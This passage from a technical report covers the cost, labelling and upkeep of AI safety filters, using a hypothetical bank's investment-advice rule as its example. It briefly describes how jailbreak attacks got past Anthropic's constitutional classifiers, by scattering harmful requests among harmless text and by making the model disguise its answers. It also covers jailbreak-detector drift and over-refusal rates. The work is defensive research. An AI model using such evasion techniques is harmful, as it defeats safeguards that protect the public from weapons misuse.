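| Does this message show a risk of harm? (MindGuard) | Three psychologists | alpha 0.57 |
| Is the emergency-number check relevant? (Lyu and colleagues) | Two trainees | kappa 0.59 |
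| How severe is the user's state, on five levels? (Lyu and colleagues) | Two trainees | kappa 0.51 |
| Is this conversation safe, and if not, which categories apply? (GuardZoo) | Three language models | all agree on 62% |
| Is this request harmful? (Iris Content Guard) | Panel of models against human majority | 88% |
| Is this answer harmful? (Iris Content Guard) | Panel of models against human majority | 83% |

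For GuardZoo, Mo and colleagues accepted a label without human review only if three models from different companies agreed on both the verdict and the categories. The models disagreed on 12,327 of 32,460 conversations, sometimes only about the category. Nobody checked the labels on which all three models agreed, although models can make the same mistake.

For Iris Content Guard, Ovalle and colleagues compared their panel of models with the majority vote of three human annotators on 2,574 requests and 4,274 answers. The panel differed from the majority on roughly 310 requests and 730 answers. Some of these differences may be due to human error.

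Wrong labels limit what any test can show. Suppose a share e of the test labels is wrong, and a filter agrees with a share a of the labels. The filter's real accuracy can differ from a only because of the wrong labels, so it must lie between

a − e and a + e.

If 12% of the labels were wrong, a filter that scored 90% against them could be anywhere from 78% to 98% accurate. A perfect filter would score 88%, because it would disagree with every wrong label. A worse filter could score higher by repeating the labellers' mistakes, which it is likely to learn if its training labels came from the same source. A difference of two or three points between filters therefore means little on such a test.

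Label errors do even more damage when violations are rare. Suppose the bank has 10,000 requests, of which 100 really ask for investment advice. Its labellers find all 100 but also mark 1% of the harmless requests as violations. The test set now has 199 labelled violations, so a perfect filter, which flags only the 100 real ones, appears to have a recall of about 50%.

The bank's test for false alarms is just as sensitive to labelling mistakes, because a filter fails if it flags any of the 3,600 items labelled harmless. If even one of those items is actually a violation, a perfect filter will flag it and fail.

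The bank can reduce this problem by having someone reread every item on which the filter and the label disagree, which should be few if the filter is good. But rereading only those items would correct the label errors that lower the filter's score and miss the ones that raise it. The bank should therefore also reread a random sample of the items on which the filter and the label agree.

People sometimes disagree about a label because they want different rules, not because one of them made an error. Achintalwar and colleagues recommend choosing annotators with different backgrounds and recording their disagreements. Lyu and colleagues settled the labels for 52 of their 94 messages by taking the more experienced trainee's label. This is quick, but it makes the answer key largely one person's judgment, so they recalculated their results with the other trainee's labels. None of their main conclusions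 changed direction, but the miss rate of the model that judged replies directly fell from 15% to 6%.

The bank could do the same with two compliance officers. If a filter passes the test with one officer's labels and fails with the other's, the bank should settle the rule before it spends money on a better model.

### The skills that the teams needed

These projects needed expertise in the subject, policy writing, annotation management, machine learning, statistics, operations and law. One person can have several of these skills, but few people are likely to have all seven.

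Subject knowledge helps a team notice what is missing. For *Between Help and Harm*, a study of how chatbots handle mental-health crises, a panel of AI researchers, psychologists, practitioners and academics with lived experience started with five categories, including "no crisis". They noticed that none covered users who describe dangerous behaviour, so they added one for risk-taking. At Verily, clinicians changed 55 of the 794 labels in the NVIDIA data, 26 from safe to unsafe and 29 from unsafe to safe. At the bank, a compliance officer might notice that a question about moving a pension is also a request for investment advice.

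Writing a policy takes a different skill from recognising a violation. The trainees who worked with Lyu and colleagues could judge individual messages before they had a rule on self-injury that a program could apply. Somebody had to turn their comments into a written rule, work out its exceptions and check how it affected other cases.

Large labelling projects also need a manager. For GuardZoo, a data company provided 20 to 30 long-term annotators, who completed training, labelled trial items and passed an exam before starting. The researchers reviewed a first batch of 200 conversations, sent back work with many errors, and then checked random samples every day. The bank may have only two labellers, but it still needs someone to write their instructions and notice when they start applying the rule differently.

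Teams needed machine-learning skill most when a filter went wrong. IBM's users could see that the implied-hate detector flagged harmless text, but they needed engineers to trace the problem to training data in a narrow style, such as social media posts, and to compare possible fixes.

Statistical mistakes are easy to make with small test sets. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports results for a Russian and English guardrail from two different test programs. The guardrail's precision on answers was 69% in one and 57% in the other. Only about 61 of the 945 answers were harmful, so fifteen more false alarms and one more miss accounted for the whole difference.

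The same team searched its test sets for items that also appeared in the training data and found that at least 27% of a set of Russian attacks did. The guardrail had caught 99.9% of that set, but the overlap makes that result much less impressive.

Operations work includes collecting users' complaints, choosing thresholds and keeping the system running. IBM built a web interface where users could mark a detector's mistakes. SonderMind (2026), a mental-health company, released 200 input and 100 output scenarios that it uses to calibrate its chatbot's guardrails, partly to avoid "door-slam" responses that cut off a harmless conversation. *Beyond Simulations* describes another mental-health chatbot, Ash, which uses a fast classifier with high recall and a slower language model that checks what the classifier flags. This design requires maintaining two models and the connection between them.

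Lawyers can affect both the data and the categories. IBM needed legal clearance for its datasets. MindGuard separates self-harm from harm to others partly because clinicians have different legal duties in the two cases. A therapist who learns of a credible threat against another person may have to protect that person or report the threat. The bank's lawyers may want separate categories for personal recommendations and general market information, if the law treats them differently where the bank operates.

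### How much time and money the work took

None of these accounts gives the total hours or cost of building a filter, and none includes a survey of the people who do this work. The most useful figure comes from MindGuard, for which Farinhas and colleagues had ten psychologists act as patients in conversations with a chatbot and asked them to spend 25 minutes on each conversation. For the other tasks, this table roughly estimates the hours from the number of labels, assuming one minute per label.

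| Task | Labels or conversations | Estimated hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| MindGuard: acting out the conversations that were later labelled | 67 conversations | 28 |
| MindGuard: labelling the messages | 3,402 labels | 57 |
| Verily: labelling both test sets | 5,188 labels | 86 |
| GuardZoo: deciding the disputed conversations, with one person for each | 12,327 labels | 205 |
| Granite Guardian: labelling pairs of requests and answers | about 30,000 labels | 500 |

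The actual times could be much longer, particularly for long conversations. The estimates also leave out training the annotators, settling disputes and meeting to agree on definitions. For a narrow rule, those meetings could take longer than the labelling. Lyu and colleagues used only 94 messages, but they held several meetings with the trainees and asked them seven further questions about how the rules should work.

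Realistic violations are particularly expensive. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 85 hours for MindGuard's test set would cost $8,500. The set contains about 42 unsafe messages, so each would cost roughly $200, even though the psychologists played high-risk patients in some conversations. The bank could pay much less per violation by asking compliance officers to write single requests for investment advice. But those requests wouldn't test how a filter handles a customer who works up to the question over ten messages.

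### Which jobs AI models now do

AI models already do much of the writing and labelling. To train MindGuard, the team and its clinical experts wrote about 300 scenarios. Language models played the patient and the therapist, and another model labelled the patient's messages several times, with the majority label used. The psychologists labelled only the test set. This is a sensible use of expensive experts, because a wrong label in the test set can mislead the team about every version of the filter it tests.

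Teams can also use a model to select examples for people to label. After the first round of labelling for Granite Guardian, Padhi and colleagues ran early versions of the model on new examples and sent annotators the 1,000 with the least certain predictions. The bank could use this method to find borderline questions in its logs, but the method would miss violations that the model confidently passes.

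People are still useful for writing cases that a model wouldn't produce. The research institute Mila trained a small suicide-prevention classifier that had an F1 of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples. Its recall was about 0.89 on a smaller set of indirect and coded cases that the developers wrote by hand, according to ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail*.

Newer models will probably take over more of this work. Llama 3.3, which flagged emergency numbers as missing from replies that already had them, dates from 2024, and a current model might well not make that mistake. A good model could also list the questions that the bank's draft rule leaves open, suggest answers and estimate how many customers each answer would affect.

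The bank still has to choose between those answers. A stricter rule would block more innocent questions from customers, while a looser one would let through more recommendations that a regulator might object to. A model can estimate both numbers, but the bank is responsible for the result. It might need far fewer annotators than IBM did, but it would still need a compliance officer with the authority to decide the rule and enough time to read the difficult cases.

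## After release: drift, retraining and risks nobody listed

A filter that passes every test before release can still fail a few months later, even if nobody has changed it. This happens through drift, when traffic, attacks or policy move away from the examples the filter was trained on. The cost to the bank depends on the cause of the drift. Some changes need only a new threshold, while others need new labels, retraining and another test of every category.

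### Four causes of decay

A filter can get worse when customers' questions change, when attackers find new ways around it, or when the bank rewrites its rule or replaces the assistant.

| What changes | Example | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' questions | A market crash makes thousands of people ask about selling | Choose a new threshold using recent harmless requests; add labelled examples and retrain if violations also sound different |
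| Attacks | A new way of disguising requests spreads online | Label examples of the attack and retrain, or redesign the filter if retraining isn't enough |
| The rule | The assistant may now say which of two funds has been more volatile | Relabel the affected examples and retrain, or edit the written policy; then retest |
| The assistant | The bank moves to a newer model | Retest the output filters on the new model's answers; reset or rebuild any probes |

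Choosing a threshold takes an afternoon if the bank already has a sample of recent harmless requests. Retraining takes longer, mostly because of the testing afterwards. If the twelve categories share a model, the bank has to retest them all in case retraining has made the model worse at some of them.

### A frozen detector and a retrained one

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a detector gets worse as new jailbreaks appear. They assembled 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless requests came from real conversations with a chatbot, but most of the attacks are partly simulated. To make 3,000 of them, the researchers drew ten prompts for each day from a set of 76, taken from a website where people voted on which jailbreaks worked. They favoured prompts that were popular or gaining votes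 at the time, and added a harmful question to each.

The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as an attack detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They also tested a version retrained every week. With thresholds set so that each version wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, the unchanged detector caught 95.8% of attacks over the whole period, and the retrained one caught 99.7%.

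The retraining needed no new human labels. The detector did just as well when trained on its own labels for each week's requests as when trained on the correct ones. Labelling that much traffic by hand would take about nine hours a week at a minute per item. At $100 an hour, that is about $47,000 a year, nearly five times the $10,000 of extra upkeep assumed in the earlier break-even calculation.

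Training a detector on its own labels worked only when it started well and retrained often. After starting with one week of human labels, the self-trained detector caught 97.3% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% for one that kept receiving correct labels. When it also retrained monthly instead of weekly, it caught 95.6%, no better than a frozen detector. A detector with a different design, a classification head on a frozen model, got slightly worse when trained on its own labels, but with correct labels it caught 99.9% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

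The bank probably can't rely on self-labelling, because its violations are much rarer. About one request in six in this dataset is an attack, so a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would correctly label nearly 3,900 attacks and mislabel only about 20 harmless requests. If 0.01% of the bank's requests are violations, the same detector would produce about 1,000 wrong labels for every 100 correct ones, and the next version would learn from those errors. At a million requests a month, the detector would flag about 1,100, which a compliance officer could check in about 18 hours at about a minute each.

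The simulated attacks also make self-labelling look easier than it may be in practice. The same 76 prompts recur for months, so a detector that recognises a new prompt once can learn from every later copy. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

### False alarms that creep upwards

A change in ordinary traffic can raise a filter's false-positive rate even when the filter still separates violations from harmless requests well. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measured this effect with a malware detector trained on three months of software files and set to flag 0.1% of harmless files. When tested on each later month in a 14-month dataset, the detector flagged 0.35% and 0.62% of harmless files in two of those months. Its ROC-AUC never fell below 0.9986, so a team monitoring only that measure would have missed the increase in false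 positives.

If each of the bank's twelve filters started at its false-positive limit of 0.084% and that rate rose by the same factor as in the worst month, each would wrongly flag about 0.52% of harmless requests. Assuming independent errors, the twelve together would block about 6% of harmless requests instead of 1%. In the malware study, monthly retraining kept the false-positive rate between 0.03% and 0.19%, except in one month when it reached 0.34%.

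The bank can monitor false alarms without labelling any requests, because nearly everything a filter flags is a false alarm when violations are rare. In a month with a million requests and 100 violations, a filter at the bank's limit with 80% recall would flag about 840 harmless requests and 80 violations. A sixfold rise in false alarms would be obvious on a chart, but a fall in recall from 80% to 60% would only reduce the total number of flags from 920 to 900, which is within normal monthly variation.

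Missed violations are therefore much harder to notice. In the malware study, new malware families grew from 1.3% to 18% of each month's malware. The detector caught 70% to 96% of the malware from new families, depending on the month, compared with 97% to 99% from known families.

Drift can also affect just part of the traffic. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a toxicity filter tested on online comments from different periods. An alarm that compared all the comments with earlier ones did not go off, but a separate alarm for identity-related harm did. The filter had also become slightly more likely to miss toxic comments. The bank should track its traffic by product, since a sudden change in questions about one fund may barely affect the total.

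*DriftGuard* got the best overall results by updating the filter with high-risk and uncertain examples instead of a balanced random sample. This seems to conflict with a result from Piet and colleagues, whose self-trained detector caught 97.8% of attacks when it used only the most uncertain half of its data, compared with 99.8% when it used everything. The results probably differ because the toxicity dataset in *DriftGuard* already had human labels, while the self-trained detector labelled its own data. Uncertain examples can improve a filter a lot if a person has labelled them, but they are also the ones a filter is most likely to mislabel.

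### New rules and new models

When the bank rewrites its rule, the filter keeps applying the old one, and some of its training and test labels are now wrong. Suppose the assistant may now say which of two funds has been more volatile. If 5% of the 1,000 training examples and 3,700 test items involve such comparisons, the bank has to relabel 235 items, which takes about four hours. Finding them could take longer, unless the labellers recorded why they counted each item as a violation. With a policy-reading guardrail, the bank edits a sentence of the policy and relabels only the affected test items.

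Replacing the assistant most affects filters that use a model's internal numbers as input. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) tested safety classifiers that use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. The researchers imitated a model update by making small artificial changes to the embeddings, and the classifiers' performance collapsed once the changes reached about 1% to 2%. The paper recommends retraining such classifiers at every model update.

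That advice is probably too strict for small updates. The researchers argue that real updates would do more damage than their artificial changes, but when Shire and Kim tested real updates, setting a new threshold was enough to bring false alarms back under control.

If the bank rents its filter, the provider may change it. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites research that found that scores from the toxicity service Perspective varied enough between evaluation periods to change the ranking of the models it was used to compare.

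*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple check for any of these changes. The operator runs the old and new versions on the same requests and calculates

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

the share of requests x on which the two versions choose different outcomes. If an update changed 1.5% of the verdicts on the bank's 3,700 test items, a compliance officer would have about 56 to read, which takes roughly an hour. D doesn't show which version is right, so someone still has to read the items. *RADE* also recommends testing each update on a fresh set of requests, because a fixed set can't contain questions that customers have only just started asking.

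### Constitutional classifiers as a record of upkeep

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers show how much work a demanding filter can need after its first version. They are meant to stop people from using jailbreaks to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models generate the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and allowed content. Developers can reuse the method for a new risk, but they have to write a new list and generate new data.

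The original system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. In a test on 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It also required 23.7% more computation than running the main model alone.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two kinds of attack that could get past this design. Some attackers scattered a harmful request among harmless material. Others made the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that it made no sense without the request. A classifier that reads only the answer lacks the information to catch these disguises, however many examples it is trained on.

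Anthropic therefore changed the design as well as the training. In the 2026 system, a probe on the main model checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a larger classifier, which reads the request and answer together. The system then combines the scores from the probe and the classifier. For comparison, the team built its own version of the 2025 design.

| | 2025 system, as first reported | 2025 design, rebuilt | 2026 system |
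|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real requests refused | 0.38% more than without it | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Computing, relative to the rebuilt design | not given | 100% | 3.5% |
| Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts | not given | 0.019 | 0.005 |

The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the new design's benefit, because the rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as different thresholds, training data or traffic. The reduction in computation is much larger. If the rebuilt design added about as much to the main model's computation as the original did, the 2026 system would add only about 0.8%. Cunningham and colleagues also mention a 40-fold reduction, but this is relative to an intermediate design that used 50% more computation than the rebuilt one.

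The evidence of better security is weaker. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the 2026 system in about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. With only one found, the true rate could be as high as 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which is above the rate measured for the old design.

The 0.05% refusal rate is below the 0.084% limit for each of the bank's twelve filters, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. But the work involved many people. The paper lists 29 authors, all at Anthropic, including 15 who worked on infrastructure and monitoring. The probe is also tied to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so each new model means more work.

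A filter can also become inadequate because the model behind it becomes more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, attributes mainly to work on security and alignment.

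The pause suggests that filters can delay a product even at a company with a large team working on them. The bank could face a smaller version of this problem if it let its assistant place orders as well as answer questions. A recommendation the classifier missed could then lead directly to a purchase, so 80% recall might no longer be acceptable.

### Why operators misjudge their own filters

After release, the bank has to judge its filters from what it learns about real traffic. Complaints and investigations take time, and many violations never come to light. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, simulated an AI company with this problem. Its users included ordinary customers and several kinds of attacker, such as people trying to jailbreak the model or extract its knowledge to train a competitor.

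Lee trained a detector to recognise malicious sessions from behaviour, such as the timing of requests and the number of refusals. The training labels were those that such a company would normally have, which are based mainly on account suspensions and are late, incomplete and sometimes wrong. Lee then tested the detector against three sets of labels. The table includes the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and roughly the share of violations in the data for a random one.

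| Labels used for the test | Sessions labelled malicious | Area under the curve | Apparent recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True labels, known only to the simulator | 3.22% | 0.993 | 99% |
| Labels confirmed by investigators | 0.70% | 0.609 | 80% |
| Everyday operational labels | 1.47% | 0.313 | 38% |

The detector was almost perfect, but it would have looked poor when measured against the company's operational labels. Attackers nobody had caught were labeled harmless, so correctly flagging one counted as a false alarm. Harmless customers the company had wrongly suspended were labeled as attackers, and letting one pass counted as a miss. A manager who saw 38% recall might pay for a new detector when the company needed better labels.

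The size of the gap depends on Lee's assumptions. Lee set the delays by hand, including a median of 90 days for attackers who extract the model's knowledge. Only 10% of those attackers' sessions receive a label. The detector also used behaviour rather than the text of messages. A bank's compliance team can recognise investment advice as soon as it reads the conversation, so its labels might be much better, at least for the conversations it reads.

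Late labels can also damage retraining. Recent violations look harmless in the data until somebody confirms them, so a filter trained on last week's traffic may learn to let them pass. Lee avoided this by discarding the end of the simulated period. The bank could leave out recent traffic that nobody has reviewed, though its filter would then learn about new violations later.

A bank that reviews only flagged requests would make the opposite mistake and overestimate its filter. It would see the 80 violations the filter caught but not the 20 it missed. A small random sample of the unflagged requests wouldn't help much, because only 20 of about 999,000 are violations and the bank would have to read roughly 50,000 to find one.

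The bank could instead read requests that scored just below the threshold, which would reveal violations the classifier narrowly missed but not those that scored much lower. Compliance officers could also write 100 new violations every few months and send them through the live system from test accounts. These wouldn't sound exactly like customers' requests, but the bank would know the right answers immediately and could see whether recall was falling.

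### Finding risks that nobody listed

All these checks depend on the bank knowing what to look for. Earlier tests that withheld a category from training suggest a filter may catch an unlisted risk if it resembles a listed one, but the bank can't count on that. It needs ways to notice new problems in its traffic, and perhaps to learn about them from other companies' mistakes.

**Active learning** selects the live requests that would be most useful to label. Markov and colleagues used it for OpenAI's 2022 moderation system. They took a random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored each item with the current model. They then chose some items at random, some with high scores and some with scores closest to 0.5. After people labelled these items, the team retrained the model and repeated the process.

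In an experiment with this method, about 40% of the selected items contained some kind of undesired content, compared with 3.4% of items chosen at random. To collect 1,000 violations, labellers would need to read about 2,500 selected items instead of 29,000 random ones, saving roughly 450 hours. Violations are much rarer at the bank, so it would find fewer with the same number of labels.

Active learning mainly finds new forms of risks that the model already scores. Only random sampling gives an entirely new risk a fair chance of appearing, but a risk that occurs once in 10,000 requests would probably not appear in a sample of 1,000.

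**Clustering** can find risks without a list of them. Software converts each message into an embedding and groups messages with similar embeddings, and a language model can then describe each group. The bank might discover that hundreds of customers are asking the assistant how to hide savings from a spouse during a divorce. Although nobody had written a rule for this, the group would stand out because it was large or growing. But ten dangerous messages in a million would probably go unnoticed in a larger group about something else.

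**User reports** arrive much sooner for some mistakes than for others. A customer whose harmless question is blocked may complain the same day, but one who is confidently told to buy a fund has no reason to complain until the fund loses money, which could take years. The bank should therefore not treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its assistant isn't giving advice.

Incident databases collect failures at other companies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), for example, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong information its website chatbot had given about discounted fares. A bank reading about this case might check whether its own assistant could misstate a fee or a refund rule. But such reports can come late. The tribunal ruled in February 2024, 15 months after the customer used the chatbot. Databases also miss failures that companies keep private, and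 a short report rarely includes enough examples to train a filter.

**Red teaming** can find a risk before any customer encounters it. Participants also produce examples, as they did at Bloomberg's four events. They are good at imagining deliberate misuse but may overlook the innocent question that leads an assistant to give bad advice. A group that mixes security specialists with branch staff, who know what customers ask, would probably find more of these questions than specialists alone.

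Automated tests can find new jailbreaks by checking whether they also work on other harmful questions. When a request led to a harmful answer, Piet and colleagues used a language model to separate the suspected jailbreak from the harmful question, then combined the jailbreak with ten other harmful questions. If the answers showed at least five kinds of harm, the system classified the request as a jailbreak. On two types of automated attack that were absent from the training data, it caught 51% and 79% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers, while the regularly retrained detector caught 10% and 14%.

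This method finds unfamiliar attacks, but it needs a filter that recognises a harmful answer, so it wouldn't discover a harm that nobody had defined. The bank could use a simpler version for investment advice. Whenever the input filter passes a request but the output filter catches a recommendation in the answer, the bank could save the request for a compliance officer to read.

Once someone has noticed a risk, the bank can write a rough policy in a day and check it for false alarms on 300 harmless requests in about five hours. That may be enough for an emergency. A filter with a full test, including 62 hours of labelling, would take two to three weeks once the bank has agreed on the rule. The times in this table are rough estimates based on these figures.

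| Method | Time from first occurrence to a tested filter | Customer data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning | About a month for a new form of a known risk | Individual messages, which people read |
| Clustering | About a month once the group is large enough to notice | Many messages, though staff can start with summaries |
| User reports | A month for wrong blocks; possibly years for bad advice | The reported conversation |
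| Incident databases | Often more than a year, because publication is slow | None |
| Red teaming | Two to three weeks, possibly before any customer is affected | None |

Privacy law allows these methods but limits how the bank can use customers' messages. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the bank needs a legal basis for using the messages to improve a filter, can use only the personal data necessary for that purpose, and can't keep identifiable data indefinitely. Removing names may not be enough, since a message about an unusual inheritance or a particular mortgage could still identify someone. Truly anonymous statistics, such as the number of questions about each product, fall outside the regulation.

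These limits also apply to the old examples that the bank keeps for retraining and retesting. A compliance officer could rewrite each useful message with different personal details, and the bank could keep only the new version. At five minutes each, rewriting 100 violations would take about eight hours. The new versions would lose some of the customers' natural phrasing, but the bank could keep them after deleting the original conversations.
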